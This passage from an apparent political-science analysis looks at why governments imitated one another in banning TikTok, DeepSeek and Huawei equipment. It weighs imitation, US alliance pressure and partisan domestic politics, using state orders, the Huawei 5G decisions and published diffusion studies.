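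The closest matches in wording are with the TikTok orders of 2022. Abbott used the phrase "the Chinese Communist Party to infiltrate the United States" that year, and in 2025 he repeated "the Chinese Communist Party to infiltrate", with the state's critical infrastructure as the target. Under the rule in Virginia's announcement, no state employee "shall download or use the" DeepSeek application on devices "capable of connecting to the internet". Little had also written "shall download or use the" about TikTok, and his list of devices ended with any "capable of internet connectivity". Governor Glenn Youngkin probably adapted the order he had used to ban TikTok in 2022.

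By 2025, many governors did not need one another's drafts because they could reuse text they had already copied or written. The wording of the bans is therefore a poor test of whether Texas's example influenced Virginia.

Officials and journalists kept track of which governments had adopted bans. In 2022, Sununu announced that New Hampshire was "joining the growing list of states" with a ban, according to the Office of the New Hampshire Governor's *Governor Chris Sununu Signs Executive Order Banning TikTok, Other Companies* (2022). In 2025, Roderick-Fitch's *Youngkin Issues Executive Order Banning DeepSeek from Government Devices* described Virginia as the second state in two days to ban the chatbot. Montana's attorney general listed other governments' DeepSeek bans in his memorandum. A governor who reads such lists knows that peers have acted. Emulation requires no more than this, but the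 lists may not have changed anyone's mind.

### Borrowed words and independent decisions

Copying another state's order is easier than writing a new one, and it may explain the wording of an order without explaining the decision to issue it. In Wisconsin, for example, Evers's administration had been discussing TikTok with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and counterintelligence specialists since at least the end of 2022, and Evers announced the decision in a television interview the week before he signed the order. Staff then had to write the text, and New Hampshire's order was available to copy.

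They also edited it with some care. Besides adding "purportedly", they changed "several Chinese companies" to "foreign actors" and added Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, to the list of banned suppliers. The borrowed text proves that they had read New Hampshire's order before writing their own, but not that Evers would have left TikTok alone if Sununu had.

The case for imitation is stronger where a ban had few or no known apps to remove. Pennsylvania's treasury department banned TikTok from 500 computers and 40 mobile phones, none of which had the app installed, according to the Anchorage Daily News. Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, named 20 Chinese apps in his ban, and an official in the responsible department did not know whether anyone had ever installed one on a state device. These bans may have been precautions, but nothing on the devices explains why the two states acted that winter.

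Some officials looked for evidence and decided against a ban, even with a respected peer's example to follow. The city council of Rapid City, in Noem's state, rejected a TikTok ban for the city's 300 devices in January 2023. Laura Armstrong, a council member, had researched TikTok and found no real evidence in the debate.

The governors who copied were also probably not deferring to anyone. In Shipan and Volden's study, smaller cities copied larger neighbours, but here Texas, with one of the largest state governments in the country, followed one of the least populous states. The official who called the governors competitive was describing rivalry more than respect. Benshoff (2022) reports that TikTok's spokesperson, Brooke Oberwetter, accused them of "jumping on the political bandwagon".

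Rivalry would still count as diffusion, because one governor's ban makes another more likely to act, but it predicts different behaviour from imitation. A governor who wants credit gains most from acting early or going further than the others, and gains little from being the thirtieth to issue the same ban. A governor who wants to avoid looking careless can wait, and feels more pressure to act as the list of states with bans grows.

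The TikTok bans fit both descriptions. Noem sought attention as the first to act, and DeWine went further than most with the list of 20 apps. Sununu, by contrast, presented New Hampshire as one more state on a list. In StateScoop's *Not all state TikTok bans are built equally*, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described something closer to learning, in which officials see that a neighbouring state has identified a problem and conclude that perhaps they should act too. They treat the neighbour's decision as evidence without examining the evidence behind it.

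### Privacy regulators and the GDPR

European privacy regulators also responded similarly to DeepSeek, but imitation is not the most likely reason. Ireland's regulator asked the company for information on 29 January 2025, a day after Italy's did, and France's said on 30 January that it would question the company. Christakis and Raj identify five concerns that recurred among privacy regulators: unclear privacy notices, data going to China, training on personal data without a clear legal basis, weak protection for children, and DeepSeek's failure to appoint an EU representative.

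The GDPR has rules on all of these. Two regulators who had never spoken could have arrived at the same list by reading it. Their similar questions are therefore weak evidence of influence, just as two governors citing the same Chinese law is weak evidence of copying.

The regulators do, however, meet in the European Data Protection Board, whose task force on AI enforcement coordinates their responses. A regulator may well act differently because of what colleagues say there, but exchanging findings and agreeing on a common approach is not the same as copying a peer to look respectable.

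Evidence of imitation would have to be something that the GDPR does not explain, such as a shared legal mistake. Christakis and Raj suggest a possible example. The GDPR's chapter on international transfers covers organisations that send personal data out of the EU. DeepSeek's users send their data straight to the company in China, so arguably no one is making a transfer in the legal sense. Some regulators seem to have treated it as one anyway. They may have picked up the error from one another, but a regulator could easily make it alone because the data does end up in China, so it is much weaker evidence than the garbled committee name.

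Regulators who enforced the same law and met regularly had good reason to copy Italy's blocks, but none did, possibly because some preferred to wait for the task force. Another likely reason is the burden of blocking a service. The regulator has to justify its legal findings, may have to defend them in court, and takes a popular product away from the public. A governor who bans an app from state phones faces little of that. If this burden is why the blocks didn't spread, the speed with which the TikTok bans spread is a poor guide to how readily governments would copy a more burdensome rule.

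## The explanation from alliance pressure and the Huawei precedent

Shutting a supplier out of a country's phone networks costs far more than deleting an app from officials' phones, because phone companies have to buy other equipment and the supplier's home country may retaliate. Yet between 2018 and 2022, Australia, Britain, Sweden and Canada all excluded Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from their 5G networks. The wish to keep up with peers might lead a governor to ban an app, but it is a weak motive for a decision this expensive.

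Alliance pressure could be a stronger explanation. On this view, governments that depend on the United States for their security restrict what it calls a threat. In *The US Way or Huawei*, Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) describe this as a relationship between a patron and its clients. The patron protects its clients with treaties, troops and weapons, and expects them to comply on matters it considers important, especially in their dealings with its main adversary.

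Huawei is the best case for this explanation because American officials made their demands in public and attached threats to them.

### The campaign against Huawei, 2018 to January 2020

On 13 August 2018 President Trump signed a defence act that barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. Ten days later, Australia's government excluded the company from the country's 5G networks. The Australian decision went further because it bound private phone companies. Trump did not go that far until May 2019, when he issued an executive order against telecoms equipment from "foreign adversaries".

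Australia had therefore gone further than the United States, and nine months earlier. Kassam and Yim (2020) describe how Australian intelligence officials weighed the risk by asking what they would do themselves if they had the powers in China's 2017 intelligence law and could use them to get into Australian phone networks.

In December 2018, Japan's government moved to keep Huawei out of official contracts while publicly denying that it had banned the company.

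In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling to the companies on it. In *Varieties of public-private co-governance on cybersecurity within the digital trade*, Huang, Deegan and colleagues rank the trade measures that governments use against risky suppliers. They place this kind of blacklisting above an outright ban, because the company can neither sell in the market nor buy there. Huawei relied on American chips and software, so the listing also threatened the equipment it made for other countries.

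Meanwhile, American officials toured allied capitals. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned that countries using Huawei could lose intelligence sharing and military ties with the United States. In 2020, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said that choosing Huawei "could well jeopardize all the information sharing and intelligence sharing" under discussion with allies. In a speech on the USC US-China Institute website, another American official called for "coalitions of caution" in high-technology dealings with China.

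The threats did not work quickly. GZERO Media's *A US / European Rift Over 5G* reported that Germany was leaning towards letting Huawei into its network a week after one of Pompeo's warnings. R Street Institute (2020) gives two reasons why many governments resisted a full ban. Huawei's products were often cheaper than those of its main rivals, Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, and a ban would antagonise a Chinese government that had promoted Huawei as a national champion.

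*Huawei, 5G and Security* (Friis and Lysne, 2021) traces how European governments found a way to restrict Huawei without joining an American campaign against China. In May 2019, officials from 32 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, met in Prague and agreed on 20 principles for building 5G networks. The principles named neither China nor Huawei. They advised governments to consider the risk that a foreign state might influence a supplier, and to look at that state's "model of governance" and whether they had security agreements with it.

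The European Union's 5G toolbox followed in January 2020. It recommended, among other measures, that governments restrict suppliers they considered risky and exclude them from critical parts of the network. Each member state could decide how far to go. Fortune (2020) reported that the EU also proposed stricter screening of foreign investment in 5G and penalties for companies that benefit from state subsidies.

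Norway, which is outside the EU, had already adopted a rule that named no one. At least half of a network's 5G base stations (the masts and radio equipment that phones connect to) had to come from countries with which Norway had security cooperation. The government said the choice of supplier was up to the phone companies. None picked Huawei for 5G, probably because running two suppliers' equipment side by side would have been expensive and difficult. Neither Huawei nor China complained publicly.

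Friis and Lysne conclude that the United States largely failed to make Europe treat China as a general threat but succeeded in making it treat 5G as a security matter. This suggests that pressure can put an issue on an ally's agenda without determining what the ally does about it.

### Britain's two decisions in 2020

The British government knew Huawei's equipment unusually well. Since 2010, a Huawei-owned centre in Britain had examined the company's products under a board that reported to the National Cyber Security Centre. In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had dealt with the risks.

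Friis and Lysne explain why inspection could not establish whether a supplier's equipment was safe. By one estimate, fully analyzing the Windows operating system would take one person 35 to 350 years of mistake-free work, and a network's manufacturer can replace its software at any time. Scanners find a virus by comparing an infected system with a clean one, but if the manufacturer hid the malicious code, no clean copy exists. A government therefore has to decide whether to trust the supplier, which depends partly on its relations with the supplier's home country.

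On 28 January 2020 the British government let Huawei supply up to 35% of base stations. It kept the company out of the network's core, which routes calls and data, and away from sensitive places such as nuclear and military sites. Britain allowed Huawei this role even though American officials had threatened for a year to limit intelligence sharing within the Five Eyes partnership, to which Britain belonged.

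On 14 July the government reversed its decision. It banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told phone companies to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Friis and Lysne write that the order also covered earlier generations of equipment, but its removal deadline applied only to 5G.

The reported official reason, Huawei's place on the Entity List, cannot fully explain the decision, because Huawei had already been on the list for eight months when Britain approved it in January. Then, in May 2020, the Department of Commerce extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools or software. Most advanced chip factories used such tools. British security officials expected Huawei to replace its usual chips with substitutes that they did not know and could not vouch for.

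According to Friis and Lysne, cynical observers thought Britain's reversal owed more to political pressure than to a new security assessment. But the two are hard to separate here, because the pressure changed the facts being assessed. A US Department of Commerce rule changed what Huawei could build, and British engineers then assessed the changed product. The engineers' argument would be sound even if Washington had written the rule solely to make Britain change its policy.

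Without the American rule, the British government would have had no new technical reason to reverse a decision it had defended six months earlier. In the terms of diffusion research, American policy raised the chance of a British ban through coercion, which includes changing another government's incentives as well as making threats.

The technical reason was not enough to produce a ban, however. Huawei lost access to the same chips for its German networks as for its British ones, but the German government did not ban it that summer. Britain differed partly because its inspection system depended on knowing Huawei's components. Its ministers also faced a revolt in their own party, where 38 MPs had voted in March for a deadline to remove Huawei.

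*Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* (Krolikowski and Hall, 2023) compares Britain, Japan and Germany. All three governments faced the same two rival powers and divisions among their experts. Japan quietly excluded Huawei, Britain publicly reversed its position, and Germany had still not formally banned the company when the paper was written.

### From the Clean Network to Canada and Germany

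While Britain was reconsidering, the State Department turned its campaign into a programme. In April 2020 Pompeo announced that messages to and from American embassies would avoid Chinese 5G equipment. By August this had grown into the Clean Network, which also covered undersea cables, cloud services and apps. Its "Clean Apps" and "Clean Store" parts aimed to keep Chinese apps out of app stores and American apps out of Chinese app stores. More than four years before DeepSeek's chatbot became popular, Washington was already asking allies to treat phone networks and phone apps as one problem.

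The State Department also signed declarations on 5G security with every NATO member in central and eastern Europe except Hungary. It asked no western European country to sign one. The declarations referred to "high-risk vendors" and did not name China. Friis and Lysne suspect that Washington was competing with Beijing for influence in these countries, many of which had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

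A declaration did not always mark a change of policy. The Czech government began removing Huawei's products after its cybersecurity agency issued a warning in December 2018, about 17 months before the government signed its declaration with the United States. The American government also offered rewards. Christie and colleagues report that it offered to help Ecuador pay off its debt to China, and that Ecuador's major phone company later chose Nokia.

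Sweden, then outside NATO, imposed the most explicit European ban. In October 2020 its telecoms regulator barred new equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese supplier, from central functions in the radio frequencies it was about to auction for 5G. Companies that bought the frequencies had until 2025 to remove existing Chinese equipment. Huawei challenged the ban in court and lost. China's government threatened to respond, and Börje Ekholm, the head of Ericsson, criticised the ban although his company stood to gain from it in Sweden. Friis and Lysne think he may have feared for Ericsson's investments in China.

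Canada, a member of both NATO and Five Eyes, waited until May 2022 to ban Huawei. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request, and China then detained two Canadians. All three went home in September 2021, eight months before the ban. By then Canadian phone companies had largely dropped Huawei on their own because they feared a later ban would force them to replace its equipment.

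Germany took longer still, although it hosts more American troops than any other country in Europe. Its IT security law of 2021 named no company, and the government could exclude a supplier only if all the ministries involved agreed. In July 2024 the government and network operators agreed that the operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. The operators could keep their antennas but would replace the Chinese software that manages them by the end of 2029.

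### The EU's move towards binding rules

By 2026 the European Commission had grown dissatisfied with the voluntary toolbox, which governments had applied unevenly, according to Euronews (2026). On 20 January it proposed a new Cybersecurity Act. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a summary of the proposal, describes mandatory measures to reduce mobile networks' reliance on high-risk foreign suppliers. Once the Commission published its list of high-risk suppliers, phone companies would have at most 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. The most serious violations could bring fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026).

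El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to shorten the deadline to two years, while Spain wanted four. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* describes a proposal by EU governments for a deadline that took account of the security risk and the available alternatives. Seventeen telecoms executives, including the heads of Deutsche Telekom, Orange and Telefónica, warned in a September letter that replacing equipment could cost up to €40 billion. China's foreign ministry cited the letter the next day as proof that the plan was "harmful to others and costly to itself", according to *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

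At the end of November, EU governments dropped one of the proposal's main powers, which would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act : l'UE renoncerait à classer la Chine* (2026) cites Politico's report that the governments feared Chinese trade retaliation. The EU could still ban or remove individual companies' equipment, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that failing to name adversaries would weaken the EU's influence.

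An explanation based on alliance pressure therefore has to include pressure from China as well. A government that depends on Washington for defence and on China for trade has reasons both to adopt a ban and to avoid one. Fear of Beijing affected a European law eight years after Australia's ban.

Germany and Spain also show that alliance membership does not determine whether a government excludes Huawei. Both belong to NATO, and they are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers. *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (El Español, October 2026) reported that Germany was taking steps toward expelling Huawei, while Spain had decided to keep the company in its mobile networks.

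The German government also had a domestic reason to reconsider. In June a fault in the railway's radio system halted the trains, and security politicians called for a ban on Chinese parts in critical infrastructure, according to dpa-AFX's *Forderungen nach Verbot chinesischer Teile in kritischer Infrastruktur* (2026). By November the German network regulator was considering whether to class 5G base stations as especially sensitive, according to Semlali's *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois* (2026), which cites the newspaper Handelsblatt. That classification could extend the restrictions to the antennas that the 2024 agreement had spared.

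### Seventy countries in October 2021

Individual cases can support almost any explanation, so Christie and colleagues compared 70 countries with large or medium-sized economies. They searched Google News for each country's name together with "Huawei" and "5G", typically relied on three or four articles per country, and scored each country's position as of 15 October 2021.

Eighteen countries scored 1, which meant they were using Huawei without apparent restrictions. Another 23 scored 2 because they were open to Huawei or working with it. A score of 3 went to 23 countries where the government had imposed considerable restrictions or signed a 5G security agreement with the United States, or where large phone companies had chosen other suppliers. Only six countries scored 4, for a full ban: Australia, Britain, Japan, Poland, Romania and Sweden.

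The raw scores favour the alliance explanation. Of the 20 NATO members in the sample, 18 scored 3 or 4, compared with 11 of the other 50 countries.

Christie and colleagues analysed the scores with ordered logit, a method for outcomes that fall into ranked categories. It assumes that each government has some underlying degree of hostility to Huawei, which nobody observes directly. Cut points divide this scale into the categories that researchers do observe:

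ln[P(Y ≤ m) / P(Y > m)] = τ_m − (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Y is a country's score, m is one of the categories, and τ_m is the cut point between category m and the next. The x terms are the country's traits, such as the number of American troops it hosts, and each b measures how strongly its trait pushes the country towards rejecting Huawei.

Each of the three explanations had its own statistical model. The threat model contained the size of a country's economy, its military spending, its distance from Beijing and whether that distance was within 6,000 kilometres. The patron model contained formal alliance or partnership with the United States, the number of American troops in the country and the American share of its arms imports. The trade model contained the country's trade with China and with the United States.

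Trade with the United States made no detectable difference, and only one of the three measures of trade with China did. All three measures in the patron model were associated with rejection, formal alliance most weakly. Hosting ten times as many troops multiplies the odds of a more hostile position by about 1.9 (the estimate is 0.283 on a logarithmic scale). The table gives the predicted chances at the two ends of each measure, with the other measures held at their averages.

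| Tie to the United States | Chance of unrestricted use of Huawei | Chance of a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest troops | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Most troops | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| No arms from the United States | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Highest American share of arms imports | 7.5% | 18.1% |
| No alliance or partnership | 40.7% | 2.1% |
| Alliance or partnership | 20.4% | 6.0% |

Even a country with the most American troops had only a one-in-four chance of a full ban. Its most likely position, at about 70%, was one of the two intermediate ones.

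*Technology War Frontier* (Li, 2024), a University of Chicago master's thesis, also found that arms supplies from a great power were pivotal to countries' policies on Chinese 5G equipment, and that concern about economic dependence mattered more than trade imbalances.

### Weaknesses in the estimates

The scores describe a single day, so they don't show who moved first. The models also lack a term for influence between adopters, such as the exposure term in a hazard model. If Romania followed Poland, or if EU members followed the toolbox, the resemblance would appear in the patron model as an effect of their American ties. Positions also changed soon afterwards. Canada would have moved from 3 to 4 in May 2022. Turkey, a NATO member, moved from 2 to 1 in March 2022, after its main telecoms company agreed to develop 5G with Huawei.

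The scoring also builds the explanation into the outcome. A country could earn a 3 by signing a 5G agreement with the United States, which is itself evidence of closeness to Washington. We would therefore expect countries close to Washington to score higher, as they did.

Similar facts sometimes led to different scores. Christie and colleagues say that agreements with the United States "effectively" shut Huawei out of the Polish, Czech and Slovak networks, but they gave Poland a 4 and the other two a 3. They gave Japan a 4 for a purchasing ban on official contracts. Only six countries are in the top category, so these choices can affect the results.

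Ten of the 23 countries with a 3 received it mainly because their phone companies had turned to other suppliers, with no government restriction in force. Spain was one, because its biggest phone company had signed deals with Ericsson and Nokia, yet five years later its government was defending Huawei's place in the country's networks. Norway was another. Christie and colleagues record "no official restrictions" there, although the government had set its rule on base stations in 2019.

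Testing each explanation in a separate model also cannot show which one is better. In Shipan and Volden's study of smoking bans, the estimated effect of imitation shrank when the other mechanisms were in the same model. Christie and colleagues used separate models because 70 countries are too few for many variables at once. But rich countries are more likely to belong to NATO and can more easily afford Ericsson's equipment, so the patron model's results may partly reflect wealth.

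The published measure of fit, the log likelihood, favours the threat model. It is closer to zero when a model fits better, and it is −106.7 for the threat model on 70 countries and −111.4 for the patron model on 68. Leaving out two countries can only bring a model's log likelihood closer to zero, so the threat model would also fit the smaller group better than the patron model does. The threat model uses four variables and the patron model three, but one extra variable does not usually account for a gap this large.

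That does not make fear of China the better explanation. Distance from Beijing had no effect in the threat model, where only a country's wealth and military spending mattered. Christie and colleagues suggest that stronger countries can better withstand Chinese retaliation.

The published results are also inconsistent. A model with four categories has three cut points, but the table of estimates lists five for each model. Christie and colleagues mention a check in which they split each of the two middle categories in two, and a model with those six categories would have five cut points.

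The table almost certainly shows that check. A model with no explanatory variables, which gives every country the sample-wide chances of a 1, 2, 3 or 4, would have a log likelihood of −90.4. Adding variables cannot lower that figure, so the table's values of −106.7 and −111.4 cannot come from models of the four-category outcome.

The predicted chances seem to come from a different estimate than the one in the table. With the table's cut points, a country with a 5.1% chance of unrestricted use would have a 33% chance of a full ban, not the 25% that Christie and colleagues report. The link with American troops has the same direction in both versions, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

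### Shared threat or pressure

American troops are stationed where governments feel threatened, so a link between troops and Huawei bans may reflect a shared fear of China. Lee, Han and Zhu (2022) argue for this reading in *Decoupling from China*, which compares Australia, Japan and South Korea and concludes that the three governments acted on their own assessments of the risk rather than on pressure from the Trump administration. Australia acted most directly, Japan was as decisive but kept a low profile, and South Korea said little. *Decoupling Chinese Technology and US Alliance Management*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also notes that Washington expected the same of its three closest Asian allies, yet they responded differently.

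South Korea fits the alliance explanation especially poorly. It hosts one of the largest American troop contingents in the world, but its government told phone companies that they could decide whether to use Huawei, and one of the smaller companies had signed with it. Christie and colleagues gave South Korea a score of 2.

India and Vietnam both fear China, but neither is an American ally or depends on American protection. India began to phase out Huawei after Indian soldiers fought Chinese troops on the border. Vietnam, which has its own territorial dispute with China, imposed no official restriction, but its phone companies avoided Huawei and one built a 5G network without it. A threat from China can therefore be enough to turn a country away from Huawei, even without alliance pressure.

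Poland and Romania are the reverse case. They have no border or maritime dispute with China, but they rely on the United States for protection against Russia. Both signed 5G declarations with the United States and are among the six countries scored as having a full ban. Their decisions are the best evidence in the sample for alliance pressure, because shared fear of China explains them poorly.

The Gulf states are evidence against the explanation from alliance pressure. Kuwait and Qatar both host major American bases, and both chose Huawei to build their 5G networks. By October 2021 Washington had designated 13 countries in the sample major non-NATO allies, and nine of them scored 1 or 2, including Thailand, the Philippines and Brazil. American protection was associated with rejecting Huawei mainly in Europe, where governments also shared the Prague principles and often the EU toolbox. Those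 common rules could explain the pattern instead, but none of the three models includes them.

### What alliance pressure predicts for AI apps

If alliance pressure explains bans on AI apps, we would expect the governments that depend most on American protection to restrict DeepSeek first. Japan, South Korea, Poland and Romania would act before countries such as Brazil or Indonesia. Dependence would matter more than technical findings, so a dependent government would restrict the app even if its own experts saw little risk, and an independent one with the same evidence might not.

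If alliance pressure explains the bans, their timing should follow Washington's demands. In 2019 and 2020 allies knew what the United States wanted, because Pompeo and Esper told them. The signal was weaker in early 2025, when the Pentagon and the Navy had blocked DeepSeek but the order to civilian agencies was still well over a year away. Bans in the first weeks of 2025 could reflect alliance pressure only if American officials had asked for them privately or if allies had guessed what Washington would want. A second group of bans should follow the 2026 order and, like the order, cover other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models.

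If alliance pressure explains the bans, allies should also restrict the products that Washington names and leave similar ones alone. An ally acting under pressure would have little reason to add Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, which the American order leaves out, but an ally worried about data reaching China would have reason to add them.

Germany and Spain resisted excluding Huawei partly because their phone companies would have had to pay to replace so much equipment. Removing a chatbot from officials' phones costs almost nothing, and China is less likely to retaliate over it. Pressure on allies that failed to exclude Huawei might therefore succeed against DeepSeek, and bans on the app should be more common among allies than bans on Huawei were. Germany does not fit this prediction, since it had no device ban by January 2026.

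The explanation also predicts that allies that banned an app to satisfy the United States would relax their bans once American officials stopped caring about the app, even if it still sent its data to China.

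## The explanation from domestic politics

Alliance pressure cannot explain why American states banned these apps, because governors don't depend on foreign allies. A simpler explanation is that banning a Chinese app was popular at home and carried little political risk, since a device ban lets a leader act against China without taking anything away from the public. In Anchorage Daily News' *As panicked states and colleges ban TikTok, students roll their eyes* (2023), Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, called the TikTok bans a "low-cost way" to express concern "without risking blowback".

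If domestic politics explains the bans, we would expect the politicians who gained most from looking tough on China to have acted first, and their bans to have inconvenienced few people.

### Governors' parties in the two waves

By 21 December 2022 at least 18 states had banned TikTok from government devices, and all of them had Republican governors, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Governors’ TikTok Bans Make Sense, Cybersecurity Experts Say*. Republicans then held 28 of the 50 governorships. If party had made no difference, the chance that all 18 had Republican governors would have been about one in 1.4 million.

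The table tracks the bans by the party of each state's governor in December 2022. The dates come from *These 31 States Have Banned TikTok on Government-Issued Devices, Networks* (Aschieris 2023), *Where Is TikTok Banned?* (Government Technology) and *As more GOP governors race to ban TikTok on state devices* (Benshoff 2022). The table leaves out Nebraska, which already had a ban, and does not count bans by single agencies. The percentages are shares of the states that could still adopt a ban.

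| Period | Republican-led states without a ban | New bans | Democratic-led states without a ban | New bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November to 4 December 2022 | 27 | 1 (4%) | 22 | 0 |
| 5 to 11 December | 26 | 6 (23%) | 22 | 0 |
| 12 to 18 December | 20 | 10 (50%) | 22 | 0 |
| 19 to 25 December | 10 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| 26 December to 22 January 2023 | 10 | 4 (40%) | 22 | 7 (32%) |

Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told Benshoff that standing up to China had become "a central tenet of what unites Republicans". Some governors may also have had personal reasons. The Washington Times (2022) noted that the governors of South Dakota and Maryland, two of the first three states to act, were possible presidential candidates for 2024. Neither ran for president.

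Democratic governors had heard the same FBI warnings, but none acted until Congress had approved the federal device ban. Louisiana acted three days after that vote and Kansas five days after, according to Associated Press' *Kansas' Democratic governor imposes TikTok ban*. From then on, Democratic-led states adopted bans almost as readily as the remaining Republican-led ones. Party therefore explains who went first much better than who eventually acted. The federal law had passed with votes from both parties, so a Democrat could ban TikTok without seeming to join a Republican campaign.

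Republicans also pressed Democratic governors at home. Louisiana's secretary of state, Kyle Ardoin, urged Governor John Bel Edwards on 19 December to follow eight other states, all led by Republicans. Edwards approved a ban a week later. In Wisconsin, Republican members of Congress called for a ban before Governor Tony Evers imposed one (Bauer 2023, *Wisconsin joins at least 20 other states in banning TikTok*). Opponents could easily have attacked a governor who refused.

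The DeepSeek bans were less partisan. Ten of the first 12 states on StateTech's list had Republican governors, and the other two were led by Democrats Kathy Hochul of New York and Laura Kelly of Kansas. Republicans held 27 governorships in early 2025, so 12 states picked at random would include at least ten Republican-led ones about 2% of the time. *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*, a later BGR list of 17 states, includes 12 with Republican governors and five with Democratic ones. A random pick of 17 states would include at least 12 Republican-led ones about 8% of the time.

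Democrats also acted sooner. New York banned DeepSeek ten days after Texas, whereas the first Democratic-led state to ban TikTok had acted 27 days after South Dakota. One Republican and one Democrat sent governors a joint letter urging them to ban DeepSeek, according to *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices* (Office of Congressman Darin LaHood). By 2025, either party could ban a Chinese app from state phones.

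### What the bans cost

Evers said only about 12 of Wisconsin's state phones had TikTok installed. His order exempted the state university system, which employs 40,000 people and uses TikTok to reach prospective students. The order therefore did not apply to the group most likely to object.

Pennsylvania's state treasurer, Stacy Garrity, a Republican, banned TikTok and DeepSeek from her department's devices without taking anything away from her staff. When she banned TikTok, none of the 540 devices had it installed, and she knew from an internal review that nobody had used it on them (Pennsylvania Treasury, *Treasurer Stacy Garrity Bans TikTok from Treasury Devices*, 2022). When she banned DeepSeek in February 2025, the department's systems already blocked any new AI platform until staff had vetted it (Pennsylvania Treasury, *Treasurer Stacy Garrity Bans DeepSeek AI from Treasury Devices*,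 2025).

Some state bodies did lose an audience. South Dakota's tourism department, for example, deleted a TikTok account with 62,000 followers. In Michigan, Governor Gretchen Whitmer kept an account with more than 200,000 followers after the state banned the app from its devices. Officials exempted the account and said her staff used it on a device that had never connected to state networks. That arrangement dealt with the security risk, but it also spared the governor the ban's main drawback, the loss of her audience.

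These figures show that the bans imposed little burden, but not why officials adopted them. If a ban imposes no burden, even a weak security argument justifies it, and an official who cares only about security would ban an app that nobody has installed yet. Maryland's chief information security officer, Chip Stewart, said officials had been considering a ban for months before the FBI's public warnings "tipped the scale".

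How officials announced their bans is better evidence of motive, because a politician gets no credit for a ban that nobody hears about. Noem publicised hers on Fox News. Among states with Democratic governors, Michigan's technology office imposed its ban in March 2023 without an announcement, Kentucky changed its employee handbook, and Maine and Delaware acted through their technology offices. In Pennsylvania, agencies under the Democratic governor already could not create or use TikTok accounts for state business before Garrity acted, according to TribLive's *Pennsylvania Treasury becomes the latest state agency to ban TikTok* (2022). Lists of announced bans therefore exaggerate the difference between the parties' policies, though they show which party wanted attention for its bans.

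Polls suggest that Republican politicians had more to gain from bans than Democrats did. In March 2023, 60% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats wanted the government to ban TikTok altogether, according to CNN (2023). Only 4% of people aged 65 or older opposed such a ban, compared with 46% of those under 30. The Hill's *Support for TikTok ban plunged over past 2 years* reports that Republicans' support had fallen to 39% by early 2025. Republican governors were still banning DeepSeek at that time. Voters may have seen the two apps differently, or governors may have been responding more to their party than to voters.

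### Party and the spread of state laws

The best evidence on that question comes from other policies. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 state policies adopted between the 1950s and 2020, on subjects from voter registration to health insurance. They used a hazard model to estimate which earlier adopters best predicted whether a state would adopt a policy.

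Their measure compares the number of nearby states that have adopted a policy with the number expected by chance. Suppose 16 of the other 47 states in the sample have adopted it. If location made no difference, about five of the 16 would be among the 15 states nearest to the one still deciding, so five nearby adopters give a score close to 0. Ten would almost never occur by chance, so they give a score of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. A score near −1 means that nearby states have mostly avoided the policy.

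DellaVigna and Kim used the same method to score how similar states are in population and economy, in presidential voting, and in party control of state government, so the coefficients can be compared directly.

| Similarity to earlier adopters | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Presidential voting | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Same party in full control | No consistent effect | 0.64 |

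A coefficient of 0.64 means that going from a score of 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. This applies only in states where one party holds the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. States with divided governments did not follow one another.

DellaVigna and Kim then checked whether party control was a stand-in for what voters wanted. They added measures of how similarly residents of different states answered national opinion surveys and of how many people moved between the states. The coefficient on voting fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the coefficient on party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. They infer that parties were increasingly setting policy from above. This is consistent with governors banning DeepSeek while their voters were losing interest in banning TikTok.

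They warn that these estimates do not establish causes, because a shared lobbyist, for example, could produce the same pattern. For causal evidence, they looked at states where one party had just gained full control. In the 1990 to 2020 data, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leaned toward that party rose by about 2 percentage points in the four years after the switch, while the chance of adopting a neutral policy did not rise. This is a large effect, since the average yearly chance of adoption was about 5% in the 2010s. They found no such effect for 1950 to 1989.

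The study's data end in 2020, before the wave of device bans. Most of its policies are laws, whereas a governor can ban an app without the legislature. Maryland and Virginia, which had divided governments in December 2022, were among the early states to ban TikTok. State measures against COVID-19 are a closer comparison because they also spread within weeks. DellaVigna and Kim analysed 76 of them week by week and found that party control was again a strong predictor, though it had not predicted the adoption of vaccination laws since 1980.

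### Party loyalty or party networks

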